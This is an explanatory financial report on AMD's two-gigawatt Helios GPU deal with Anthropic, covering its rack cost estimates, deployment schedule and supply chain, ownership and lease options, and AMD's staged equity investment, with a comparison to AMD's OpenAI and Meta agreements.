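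Rack prices give a narrower estimate. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $69,000 to $76,000 for each GPU with its share of the other equipment. TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* (2025) put the price at about $3 million, but that was nine months earlier, before AMD had finished the product, so the newer figure is probably more reliable. Still, AMD has not published a price for the rack or the GPU, and a buyer of several thousand racks would expect a discount.

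| Assumption | 1 gigawatt | 2 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt counts racks, $5–5.5 million each | $20–22 billion | $41–45 billion |
| Gigawatt counts an efficient site, $5–5.5 million per rack | $18–20 billion | $36–40 billion |
| Gigawatt counts an average site, $5–5.5 million per rack | $14–15 billion | $27–30 billion |
| Gigawatt counts racks, $3 million each | $12 billion | $24 billion |

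Hu's description fits all these totals, so it does little to confirm any one row. About $20 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable central estimate. The two-gigawatt column shows the value of the largest order the announcement allows, and Anthropic may take less.

AMD may also receive less than the full price of a rack. It calls Helios a reference design, which companies such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro use to build their own versions, and in late 2025 it sold the manufacturing business of ZT Systems, a server maker it had acquired. If another company sells Anthropic the finished racks, part of the price will cover that company's assembly work, its profit and parts from other suppliers. AMD's revenue would be only what the company paid it for GPUs, CPUs and networking. AMD has not said who will build Anthropic's racks.

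A different chip could also lower the total. On November 12 AMD introduced the MI450X, which has the same computing core as the MI455X but only 288 gigabytes of memory. Peddie expects it to cost less. The July announcement has "MI450 Series" in its headline but specifies the MI455X, and neither company has announced a switch.

Even the first gigawatt would be a very large sale for AMD. In August, the company reported total revenue of $21.8 billion for the first half of 2026, including $6.7 billion from its data-center business in the second quarter. At $20 billion, one gigawatt would equal about nine months of data-center sales at that quarter's pace. The effect on any single year's revenue depends on how quickly the racks are delivered.

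The sums in the table are also well below the cost of building a gigawatt of data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt site cost $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. That left $15 billion to $25 billion for the land, the building, the power and cooling systems and everything else. If a site for Helios needed the same amount on top of $20 billion of racks, it would cost $35 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, or $70 billion to $90 billion for two. This estimate is rough because it combines Nvidia's figures from 2025 with a price reported in the press in 2026.

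AMD would receive less than 60 percent of that total, and the rest would go to builders, equipment makers and landowners. Anthropic could rent the sites instead of paying for construction directly, which would spread the cost over many years. It would also have running costs, such as electricity. A gigawatt drawn all year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $526 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour.

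## When and where will the chips be installed?

Anthropic is due to start installing its first gigawatt of AMD chips in the first half of 2027. The companies haven't said when they expect to finish it, set dates for the second gigawatt, or named a site for either. AMD said in November 2026 that Anthropic already had its first Helios racks running, so the 2027 date probably refers to large-scale installation.

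### The schedule

Some reports made the schedule in AMD's July release sound firmer than it is. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts* says "First gigawatt ships H1 2027", but the article says that deployment begins then. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* says the companies plan to have the hardware "up and running" in 2027, which readers could easily take to mean all 2 gigawatts.

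Completing a gigawatt by mid-2027 would be extremely fast. Between January 1 and June 30, Anthropic would have to install roughly 3,600 to 4,100 racks, or about 140 to 160 a week. At the price reported in the press, those racks would cost $18 billion to $22 billion. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) reports that AMD expects only $17 billion in revenue from all its products in the fourth quarter of 2026. Anthropic would also take a third of the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD hardware planned for all customers in 2027, and would do so in six months.

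At a slower, more believable pace, assumed here to be 100 racks a week, the first gigawatt would take 36 to 41 weeks to install. Anthropic would finish in September or October 2027 if it started in early January 2027, and in March or April 2028 if it started at the end of June. Both cases fit the announced schedule, but the start date would affect the year in which AMD books much of the revenue.

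Installation of the second gigawatt could start before the first is complete, or years later. AMD plans to release its MI500 Series in 2027 and its MI600 Series in 2028, each with a new version of the Helios rack, so by 2028 the MI455X would be at least one generation behind.

### From an order to a working cluster

A rack of GPUs passes through several companies before Anthropic can use it. First, silicon wafers spend months in a chip factory. Another plant then cuts the wafers into chips and mounts the chips beside stacks of HBM4 memory, a step called advanced packaging. AMD buys the wafers and the memory from other companies, so it doesn't fully control how fast either is made.

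Manufacturers such as Sanmina and Wiwynn then build the GPUs into trays and the trays into racks. They have to check each rack for coolant leaks and bad connections before it leaves the factory. At the data center, technicians connect it to power, coolant and the network that links it to other racks.

The last step is acceptance testing. Engineers typically run the racks under heavy load for days to make weak parts fail early, then check that thousands of GPUs can exchange data without errors. After that, Anthropic would load Claude and compare its speed and answers with results from other chips. A rack can therefore ship and have power weeks before it serves a customer.

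If we assume four months for the wafers, two for packaging and chip testing, one for rack assembly, and one for delivery, installation and acceptance, a rack that went live on June 1, 2027 would depend on wafers that entered the factory around October 1, 2026. *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's November results call published by 东方财富网, reports that AMD's inventory had already grown to $11.5 billion by the third quarter, mainly to support data-center sales. A long lead time helps to explain that growth.

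A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one of the likelier causes of delay, because AI chipmakers are all competing for it. AMD told analysts in November that demand exceeded supply and that it was working with its suppliers to produce more wafers, substrates, memory and packaging, 东方财富网 reported. A shortage of any one of these would delay the whole rack.

The quantities are large for AMD. Its customers received about 159,000 data-center GPUs in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AMD postQ* (Sharma, 2026). Anthropic's first gigawatt alone would need about 261,000 to 293,000, or five to five and a half months of shipments at that rate. The 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would need roughly 780,000 to 880,000, but a year of shipments at the second-quarter rate would total only 636,000. AMD would have to raise its output by 23 to 38 percent while switching from the MI350 Series to a larger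 and more complicated product.

New products also tend to have low yields at first, meaning fewer of the units made work properly. AMD expected Helios yields to improve as production grew, according to the summary in StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of AMD's August call. Low yields wouldn't stop Anthropic from starting on time, but they could spread the first gigawatt over more months.

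Power and buildings are harder to speed up than chip production. A chipmaker short of one part can sometimes pay a supplier to add a shift, but nobody can add a grid connection or a substation in a few weeks. Developers also face growing public opposition to data centers, largely because of rising electricity costs. If Anthropic's sites weren't ready, AMD could send the racks to another customer, and Anthropic might then have to wait for later ones.

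Software problems are less likely to delay the start date than to reduce how much useful work the racks do. Anthropic got its software running on AMD hardware in a weekend, but that was on the older MI355X, not the MI450. AMD has since released ROCm 10, which is meant to start large clusters faster and keep long jobs running when something fails. Slow startup and interrupted jobs are problems that appear when a company moves from a few racks to thousands.

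A late start is fairly unlikely, because a few dozen working racks by June would meet the start date. A late finish is much more likely, because AMD's suppliers, the rack makers and the site owners would all have to keep to their schedules for most of a year to avoid it.

### How far Helios production has come

AMD has so far met the dates it gave for Helios in the summer. On July 23 it said the racks were in production. On August 4, Su told analysts that shipments would begin later that quarter and increase through the fourth quarter and into 2027. She also said customer demand was ahead of AMD's first forecast. AMD wrote in its results that day that Helios "begins to ramp" (AMD, 2026).

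The first shipments had gone out by November 3. Kovar quotes Su as saying that "lead customers including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Oracle" had quickly brought their first racks online. OpenAI had expected to start in the fourth quarter, so it was on schedule.

For Anthropic, this was earlier than the July announcement required. Its first racks are probably for testing and early use, since Su didn't say that the gigawatt-scale deployment had begun. These few racks should still help Anthropic's engineers find faults in their software months before thousands more arrive.

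Su did not say how many racks any customer had, and "online" could mean anything from a laboratory test to full service. Meta had begun testing Helios by July. 박 reported that in November Reuters still described Meta as testing early systems. Su said the customers were running their latest models and seeing very strong performance, but she gave no figures.

AMD's sales forecast is better evidence that production is growing. The company expects revenue to rise by about 27 percent from the third quarter to the fourth, and its AI chips to bring in more than its server CPUs for the first time. AMD could hardly reach that forecast without shipping many more Helios racks. Su expected deployments to rise substantially as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began shipping their own systems, though she also said production was still at an early stage.

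Supply for 2027 looks better than it did in the summer. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet the chip manufacturer TSMC and other suppliers. Afterward, she said AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. On the November call, she said AMD had obtained more parts since August and customers had expanded their plans. So the extra supply may already have buyers.

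Anthropic will compete for racks with customers that signed earlier. OpenAI expects its deployments to speed up throughout 2027, and Meta is preparing to install Helios on a similar scale. AMD has not published its allocation, but if OpenAI and Meta each took 1 of the 3 gigawatts planned for that year, only 1 would be left for Anthropic, Microsoft, Oracle and everyone else. Anthropic's first gigawatt would then run into 2028.

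### Where the racks will go

Neither company appears to have said publicly where the 2 gigawatts of chips will be installed. The July release names no site, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* described the data centers as "as-yet-undetermined" soon afterward. In November, Su said AMD knew which data centers its 2027 GPUs were going to, which suggests that Anthropic has now chosen at least its first sites.

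The racks will probably be installed at several sites. The Colossus 1 data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceX draws a little over 300 megawatts, so one gigawatt would fill about three sites of that size. Spreading the racks out causes little trouble for inference, because each customer's request needs only a small share of the chips. It causes more trouble for training, because huge numbers of GPUs have to exchange data constantly.

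Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would build data centers in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack. Some of the racks could go there, but the AMD release doesn't mention these sites. Microsoft could also host some racks. It is installing Helios in its Azure data centers to run advanced models for itself and its AI customers, and Anthropic already rents computing from Azure. Oracle and smaller cloud companies such as Vultr and TensorWave are also buying Helios racks, which they could rent to Anthropic.

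If Anthropic did rent from one of these companies, the same racks might appear in two announcements. For example, Microsoft and Anthropic could both count a gigawatt that AMD sold only once, to Microsoft. Adding up AMD's announced deals could therefore overstate its sales.

### Who would own the chips

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would buy AMD chips for its own data centers and lease more capacity through cloud providers and neoclouds. The companies haven't confirmed this or said how they would divide the 2 gigawatts between the two. "Its own data centers" could include buildings that Anthropic rents from a developer for many years and fills with chips it has bought.

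Buying the chips gives Anthropic the most control. It can decide which models run on them and keep using them once they are paid for. But it needs about $20 billion for each gigawatt of racks, and it loses money if customer demand is too low or if a better chip makes the MI455X uncompetitive sooner than expected.

When Anthropic leases instead, the cloud provider pays for the chips upfront. Suppose a neocloud buys a rack for $5 million and rents it to Anthropic for $2 million a year, under a three-year contract that Anthropic can't cancel. Anthropic owes $6 million whether or not it uses the rack. The neocloud recovers the purchase price and has $1 million left for power, staff and interest, which may not be enough. Its profit depends on what someone will pay for the rack after those three years. If Anthropic could leave after one year, the neocloud would risk ending up with $2 million and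 a used rack, so it would charge a much higher rent.

Anthropic could also lease AMD's chips from a financing company instead of paying the whole price upfront, as it does with some of Google's chips. No such plan has been reported.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Who pays for the racks | Who loses if the chips sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic buys | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
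| Anthropic leases on a long, fixed contract | Cloud provider or neocloud | Cloud provider or neocloud | Anthropic during the contract, the provider afterward |
| Anthropic leases on a short contract | Cloud provider or neocloud | Cloud provider or neocloud | The provider, soon after Anthropic leaves |
| Anthropic leases from a financing company | Financing company | Financing company, mostly with borrowed money | Anthropic during the lease |

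AMD gets paid in each case, either directly or through the company that builds the racks, but whose ability to pay it depends on varies. Microsoft could buy a gigawatt of racks with its own money, whereas a small neocloud would need to borrow, and its lenders would first want to see a firm contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic failed to pay its rent, the neocloud and its lenders would take the first loss. AMD would keep the money from racks it had already sold but would probably lose later orders.

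### The possible AMD backstop

AMD might take on more of that risk by backstopping Anthropic's future data-center leases. The Wall Street Journal reported talks about such an arrangement. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes it as AMD backstopping some of the construction debt. The two descriptions are compatible because developers usually borrow to build and repay the loan from the tenant's rent, so a promise to cover the rent also protects the lender.

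If Anthropic rented a building for $100 million a year for 10 years and AMD guaranteed all the rent, AMD would owe nothing as long as Anthropic paid. If Anthropic stopped paying after three years and the building stayed empty, AMD would owe $100 million a year for the remaining seven, or $700 million. If the landlord instead found a new tenant after one year at $70 million a year, AMD would owe $100 million for the empty year and $30 million for each of the next six, or $280 million. The contract could also limit what AMD owes to, for example, $200 million and leave the landlord with the rest of the loss.

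AMD would normally have the right to recover from Anthropic what it had paid. That right might be worth little, since a company that couldn't pay its rent would probably owe money to many others too.

The backstop would lower borrowing costs because the lender would lose money only if both Anthropic and AMD failed to pay. Borrowing to build data centers is already expensive. In July 2026, Meta sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a project in Texas at 7.5 percent interest, 2.875 percentage points more than the U.S. government paid to borrow for 10 years. A developer building for Anthropic would probably have to pay more than Meta did, because Anthropic is younger and recently made a loss.

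Even a small cut in the interest rate would save a lot of money. The land, building and power equipment for a gigawatt cost very roughly $15 billion to $25 billion, based on Nvidia's 2025 figures. If a developer borrowed all of it, lowering the rate by one percentage point would save $150 million to $250 million a year at first. Anthropic could receive part of the saving as lower rent. AMD could charge a fee or ask Anthropic to fill the building with AMD chips.

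OpenAI and Nvidia have reportedly discussed a much larger guarantee, in which Nvidia would back as much as $250 billion of the debt for an OpenAI data center in Ohio and OpenAI would buy Nvidia's chips in return. Nvidia can afford larger guarantees than AMD, which had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The full construction cost of even one gigawatt would exceed that amount, so AMD would probably guarantee only part of the rent or a limited number of years.

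The main argument for a backstop is that AMD can't sell racks to a customer with nowhere to put them. If Anthropic does well, AMD gains a large sale at almost no cost. The danger is that Anthropic would be most likely to miss its rent during a general slump in AI, when AMD's chip sales and the value of its Anthropic shares would also be falling and the landlord would struggle to find another tenant.

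There is no public evidence that AMD has signed a backstop for Anthropic. AMD lists "guarantees, leases and other commercial commitments" among the risks in its July release, but the same phrase appears in its August results and seems to be standard wording. AMD also had guarantees before this deal. OpenCapital's *guarantor obligations maximum exposure* lists the most AMD could have owed under them as $4.10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but does not identify whose obligations they covered. A sharp rise in that figure would suggest that AMD had backed another customer's obligations, though not necessarily Anthropic's.

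## How is AMD's investment of up to $5 billion structured and staged?

AMD has so far invested half of the $5 billion. On November 20, 2026, it bought $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares at $83 each, the price public investors paid in Anthropic's stock-market listing. AMD has said it expects to invest through its 2028 fiscal year, but neither company has disclosed what has to happen before AMD invests the other half.

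### From the July commitment to the November purchase

In July, AMD called its commitment a "strategic equity investment" but gave no share price. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that investors had last bought Anthropic shares in a May and June funding round, at $58.90 each after adjusting for a later ten-for-one split. AMD did not buy at that price. The Wall Street Journal and BTW Media reported that AMD would pay as Anthropic's deployment reached agreed milestones.

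The first payment came with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). On November 10, Anthropic amended its prospectus to add a $26 billion private placement of shares alongside the IPO, with seven of its suppliers, including AMD, as buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), the suppliers made separate commitments, so AMD would not have had to cover for a buyer that dropped out. The placement could go ahead only if the IPO did, but the IPO could go ahead without the placement.

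Each supplier agreed to invest a fixed dollar amount at the IPO price, so a higher price meant fewer shares. Anthropic expected to sell at $70 to $78 a share, and at the midpoint of $74 AMD would have received about 33.8 million shares. Anthropic set the price at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors, citing the final prospectus, reports that AMD bought 30,120,481 shares for $2.5 billion. The table shows what all seven suppliers bought.

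| Buyer | Amount paid | Shares bought | What it supplies, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud computing and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | GPUs, largely through cloud providers |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | GPUs and Helios racks |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | AI chips on lease |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | High-bandwidth memory |
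| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud computing |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Chip manufacturing, through TSMC |

AMD's part was a little under a tenth of the placement. Anthropic paid the banks that ran the IPO about 56 cents for each share they sold, but it paid no such fee on the placement. That saved it about $17 million on AMD's shares.

AMD now owns 0.23 percent of Anthropic, counting only the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the two sales. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.11 trillion on that basis. AMD's stake falls to roughly 0.17 percent if one also counts shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, such as those due to employees and to Amazon. The total is then more than 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion, which is the valuation many headlines used.

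Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, the day before AMD's purchase closed. At that price AMD's holding was worth $3.36 billion, a paper gain of about $858 million, or 34 percent. The gain equals more than a third of AMD's third-quarter profit of $2.428 billion (*Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit*, 2026). Every $10 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the holding by about $301 million. U.S. accounting rules generally require companies to count such changes in their profits, so AMD's quarterly earnings will probably become harder to interpret.

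AMD would have gained even more if it had invested in July. At $58.90 a share, $2.5 billion would have bought 42.4 million shares, about 12.3 million more than AMD received. Those extra shares would have been worth $1.4 billion at the opening price. The delay helped Anthropic, which raised the same money by selling a smaller stake.

### What a Class N share gives AMD

Anthropic sold the suppliers Class N shares, while the public bought Class A. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the two classes as identical except for voting and conversion. If Anthropic pays a dividend of $1 a share, AMD receives $1 for each of its shares, just as Class A holders do. Class N shares carry no vote unless the law requires one, while each Class A share carries one vote.

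AMD gives up very little by not voting, because a holder of 0.23 percent would have had almost no influence over Anthropic even with full voting rights. Anthropic's founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so they could outvote all the public shareholders together. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board.

The arrangement is more useful to Anthropic, which describes the holders of its Class N shares as primarily "strategic business partners". Several of those partners compete with one another. AMD would like Anthropic to buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia presumably wants the opposite. Without votes, neither can use its shares to influence Anthropic's purchases. Nonvoting shares also involve less paperwork, because U.S. law generally does not require a buyer to notify antitrust regulators before acquiring them.

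These stakes are harder for outside investors to see. Anthropic's prospectus identifies its principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this leaves even Amazon and Google out of the sections where an investor would normally look for them. AMD's stake is too small for this to matter much.

AMD's Class N shares lack votes, but they generally turn into Class A shares when AMD sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer then has ordinary voting shares that it can trade on Nasdaq, so AMD should not have to accept a lower price.

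AMD also has no lock-up, an agreement that often bars early investors and employees from selling for about six months after an IPO. But Anthropic did not register the placement shares with U.S. regulators, so they are restricted securities. Under the usual rule, AMD would have to hold them for six months before selling on the open market, unless Anthropic registered them sooner. AMD could sell them privately before then.

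Six months after the purchase is May 20, 2027. Anthropic is due to begin installing the first gigawatt in the first half of that year, so AMD may be free to sell before Anthropic has installed most of the racks. The public bought 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, and AMD's holding is less than 3 percent of that, so AMD could probably sell gradually without moving the price much. It has not announced a plan to sell.

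### Why AMD paid before the 2027 deployment

If AMD's payments follow deployment milestones, as the press reported, the November purchase came surprisingly early, because Anthropic had only its first Helios racks running. AMD and Anthropic may have tied part of the investment to the listing from the start, Anthropic may have met an early milestone, or the companies may have changed the terms after July.

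AMD's purchase counts toward the $5 billion rather than adding to it. In the final prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic said AMD's purchase "will satisfy a portion of its commitment" to buy shares under the July hardware supply agreement. AMD therefore has at most $2.5 billion left to invest.

That passage also shows that AMD's investment is part of a signed hardware supply agreement, so the chip order is firmer than a plan to cooperate. It does not show how many racks Anthropic has to buy.

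AMD's $2.5 billion payment was most likely tied to the IPO from the start. AMD had to pay only if the IPO went ahead, and the IPO also set the price and the date. A payment for installed racks would normally be due whether or not Anthropic went public. All seven suppliers bought on the same terms, including Micron and TSMC, which do not install anything at Anthropic. The $2.5 billion is also exactly half of the maximum, which looks more like a planned installment than a sum based on the few racks Anthropic had running.

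Nvidia's report for the quarter to October 2025 mentioned an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, "subject to certain closing conditions". A year later Nvidia bought $10 billion of shares in the placement, and Cape Fear Advisors lists no other Anthropic shares held by Nvidia. Cape Fear Advisors infers that the purchase fulfilled the earlier agreement, though neither company has confirmed this. If so, Nvidia also promised money alongside a computing deal and paid it only when Anthropic went public.

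Google chose to make its purchase, which Anthropic called an "exercise in full of its option" under a financing agreement from earlier in 2026. Anthropic used the word "commitment" for AMD, and a company can satisfy a commitment before it comes due only by agreeing to pay early. AMD was therefore probably obliged to buy once the IPO went ahead.

The first $2.5 billion may still have been tied to an early milestone, such as Anthropic having a working Helios rack, which AMD's chief executive said it had by November 3. The two companies might then have waited a few weeks for the IPO to set a fair price. But AMD would have been investing half of the money when Anthropic had installed only a tiny fraction of the 2 gigawatts, which would have been an odd way to encourage it to install the rest.

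There is even less evidence that the companies changed the terms. AMD had said in August that its investment depended on contingencies, which could have included both an IPO and a deployment milestone. If so, The Wall Street Journal's report was right about the second half of the money but incomplete about the first.

### What could release the other half

AMD might have set conditions like those in Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google, which both tie part of the funding to milestones. According to Rijo, Amazon's milestones depend on units of computing capacity, and Google's can depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the copies it filed. A capacity target would suit AMD better, because Anthropic could reach a revenue target while running Claude on other companies' chips.

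Suppose AMD had agreed to invest $1.25 billion when Anthropic finished each gigawatt. If Anthropic installed the first and declined the second, AMD would invest $3.75 billion in total. If Anthropic didn't finish the first until 2029, AMD might owe nothing more, depending on whether the contract made the end of AMD's 2028 fiscal year a deadline. AMD said only that it expected to invest during that period.

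The price of the remaining shares matters just as much. If AMD pays the market price at the time, and that price is $111.50, the second $2.5 billion will buy 22.4 million shares, bringing AMD's total to about 52.5 million, or 0.39 percent of the shares now outstanding. If the contract instead lets AMD buy at $83 whatever the market price, AMD would receive 30.1 million shares worth $3.36 billion, and Anthropic would lose about $858 million of value by reaching the milestone.

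AMD's investment gives Anthropic less reason to keep installing AMD's racks now that Anthropic is a listed company. A supplier's promise to invest $2.5 billion is valuable to a private company, which may struggle to raise that much elsewhere, but a listed company of Anthropic's size can sell the same shares to almost anyone. Unless AMD has agreed to pay more than the market price, Anthropic gains little from taking AMD's money instead of another investor's, and would hardly spend about $20 billion on a gigawatt of racks to get it.

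AMD's annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, should be the first to include the purchase, and may also state how much of the commitment remains. AMD does not have to publish the milestones if it considers them confidential and immaterial to investors. Amazon's and Google's targets remain secret for similar reasons.

### How Anthropic's other suppliers invested

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all invested in Anthropic alongside computing deals, and each promised at least as much as AMD.

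Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in July Amazon had $15 billion left to provide under a funding arrangement that ends 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the IPO counts as that event, the arrangement runs until May 2029.

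Amazon took much of its stake as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, in this case a fixed 1.84 billion Class N shares at about $3.37 each. At $83 each, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times the $6.2 billion that Amazon had lent. A cap on Amazon's ownership delays the conversion of most of the notes. AMD instead fixed the dollar amount it would invest and let the number of shares depend on the price. It therefore received fewer shares when Anthropic raised the IPO price, while the value of Amazon's claim increased.

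Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and $30 billion if milestones are met. EconoTimes reported that Google's November purchase partly fulfilled existing obligations. Google now owns about 13.3 percent of Anthropic, and a contract limits its stake to 14.99 percent.

In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. Some of Nvidia's investment could return to Nvidia, because Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing and Microsoft buys GPUs from Nvidia. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft have since grown to $47.2 billion.

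The table compares the size of each investment with that of the accompanying computing deal. The AMD figure uses the estimated price of all 2 gigawatts of racks.

| Supplier | Agreed investment | Anthropic's computing deal | Investment as a share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $13 billion, plus up to $20 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | Up to $40 billion | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services and an estimated $125–150 billion of TPUs | 15–16% |
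| Microsoft and Nvidia together | $15 billion | $30 billion, as first agreed | 50% |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | An estimated $36–45 billion | 11–14% |

These percentages are rough. Amazon made some of its investments years before the latest computing deal, and Anthropic may spend more than the minimums it owes Amazon and Google, or may spend less than the full amount with AMD. Still, AMD's investment does not appear unusually large for an order of this size.

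Broadcom's financing is much closer than AMD's to a seller paying for its own sales. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as payment for the chips it leases to the company. Anthropic can use the notes only for that rent, and Broadcom provides no cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. AMD paid cash for shares, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has to spend that cash on AMD's racks.

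### Is AMD paying for its own sales?

Critics of vendor financing worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is. *Anthropic as AI Infrastructure Race Accelerates*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), lists the growing financial ties between AI companies and their suppliers among the questions the AMD deal raises. The best-known precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone companies, which used it to buy the makers' equipment. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the makers lost both the loans and future orders.

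This can make a seller's accounts look stronger. Suppose a chipmaker invests $100 million in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $50 million to make. The chipmaker reports $100 million of revenue and $50 million of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $50 million. In return it holds shares with a stated value of $100 million, and if those prove worthless, it has in effect given the chips away.

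AMD's investment could fund only a small part of Anthropic's purchases from AMD. If Anthropic spent the whole $5 billion on AMD's racks, it would still need another $31 billion to $40 billion from other sources to pay for 2 gigawatts. The $2.5 billion that AMD has already paid would cover 11 to 14 percent of the first gigawatt.

Anthropic also had plenty of other money. It received about $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from the placement, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). AMD's purchase was about 2 percent of the total, or roughly two weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic did not yet have the IPO money when it made the deal in July, but it had raised $65 billion in its funding round only weeks earlier. Because it had that money and badly needed more computing, it probably would have ordered AMD's chips without the investment, though perhaps fewer of them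 or on different terms.

The price AMD paid is further evidence against a hidden subsidy. A chipmaker could hide a discount by overpaying for its customer's shares, but AMD paid the same price as the public in the IPO, and the shares were trading far higher by the time its purchase closed. Many investors would have liked a guaranteed $2.5 billion allocation. Any favor in this half of the investment therefore went from Anthropic to AMD, although AMD had agreed to buy before it knew the price.

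Even if Anthropic didn't need the money, AMD may have invested because it expected the shares to rise. It may also have wanted to win a customer that already had three other families of chips and would have to rewrite software to use a fourth. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised to invest, so Anthropic could reasonably expect the same from AMD. If AMD offered the investment to win the order, the order is slightly weaker evidence that customers prefer its chips. The companies have not published their negotiations, so outsiders can't tell how much the investment influenced the order.

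The objection would be stronger if Anthropic bought much less than the announced maximum. For example, 300 megawatts of racks would cost $5.4 billion to $6.75 billion at the estimated price. AMD's first $2.5 billion would then equal 37 to 46 percent of the sale, and AMD has no announced right to return the shares for a refund. AMD gave up some of its protection against small orders by paying half of the investment before the large-scale deployment. It can still sell the shares, but their price might well be falling if Anthropic cut its orders sharply.

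AMD could survive a large loss on the shares. If Anthropic's stock fell 80 percent from the IPO price, AMD would lose $2 billion, less than its profit for the third quarter. In the same slump, AMD could also lose the second gigawatt, worth about $20 billion in sales, and be left with parts it had ordered for racks that had no buyer. If AMD had also guaranteed some of Anthropic's rent, as the two companies have reportedly discussed, it might have to start paying that rent.

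## How does the deal differ from AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta?

AMD gave OpenAI and Meta each a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which they earn by buying its chips. Anthropic gets no warrant under the announced terms. Instead, AMD is paying cash for shares in Anthropic. The two earlier orders are also each up to three times as large and cover several generations of chips. AMD has disclosed that OpenAI and Meta must each buy a first gigawatt.

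### OpenAI's 6 gigawatts

AMD and OpenAI announced their agreement on October 6, 2025. According to AMD (2025), OpenAI was to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 Series in the second half of 2026, followed by later chips. AMD now describes the deal on its website as "up to" 6 gigawatts.

OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that U.S. companies file after a major event. AMD did not describe the other 5 gigawatts as binding. OpenAI can buy the chips itself or through authorized third parties, so a cloud company could buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still earn AMD shares.

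The warrant lets OpenAI buy the shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million for all 160 million. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 chips, and the whole warrant vests only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, the last of which is $600. After a tranche vests, OpenAI must still meet technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares. AMD's summary of the warrant doesn't specify those conditions, the lower price targets or the number of shares in each tranche.

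RTÉ reported at the time that AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267.23 billion, or about $165 a share. The price would have to more than triple to reach the $600 target for OpenAI's last tranche, and by then AMD's existing owners would have gained roughly $700 billion.

OpenAI also has a deadline of October 5, 2030, when the warrant expires. To earn every share, OpenAI would have to buy about 1.5 gigawatts a year from late 2026. That is half of the roughly 3 gigawatts that AMD and its customers plan to install in 2027.

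### Meta's 6 gigawatts

Meta's agreement, announced on February 24, 2026, is also for up to 6 gigawatts over several generations of chips. Its first gigawatt will use a custom GPU that AMD is adapting from the MI450 for Meta's workloads. AMD (2026) scheduled the first shipments for the second half of 2026.

Meta had worked much more closely with AMD than Anthropic had. It had already installed millions of EPYC CPUs and large numbers of older Instinct GPUs. The two companies had developed Helios through the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-center hardware designs. Under the agreement, Meta will be a lead customer for two generations of EPYC. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company wanted the GPUs to run inference efficiently and diversify its supply.

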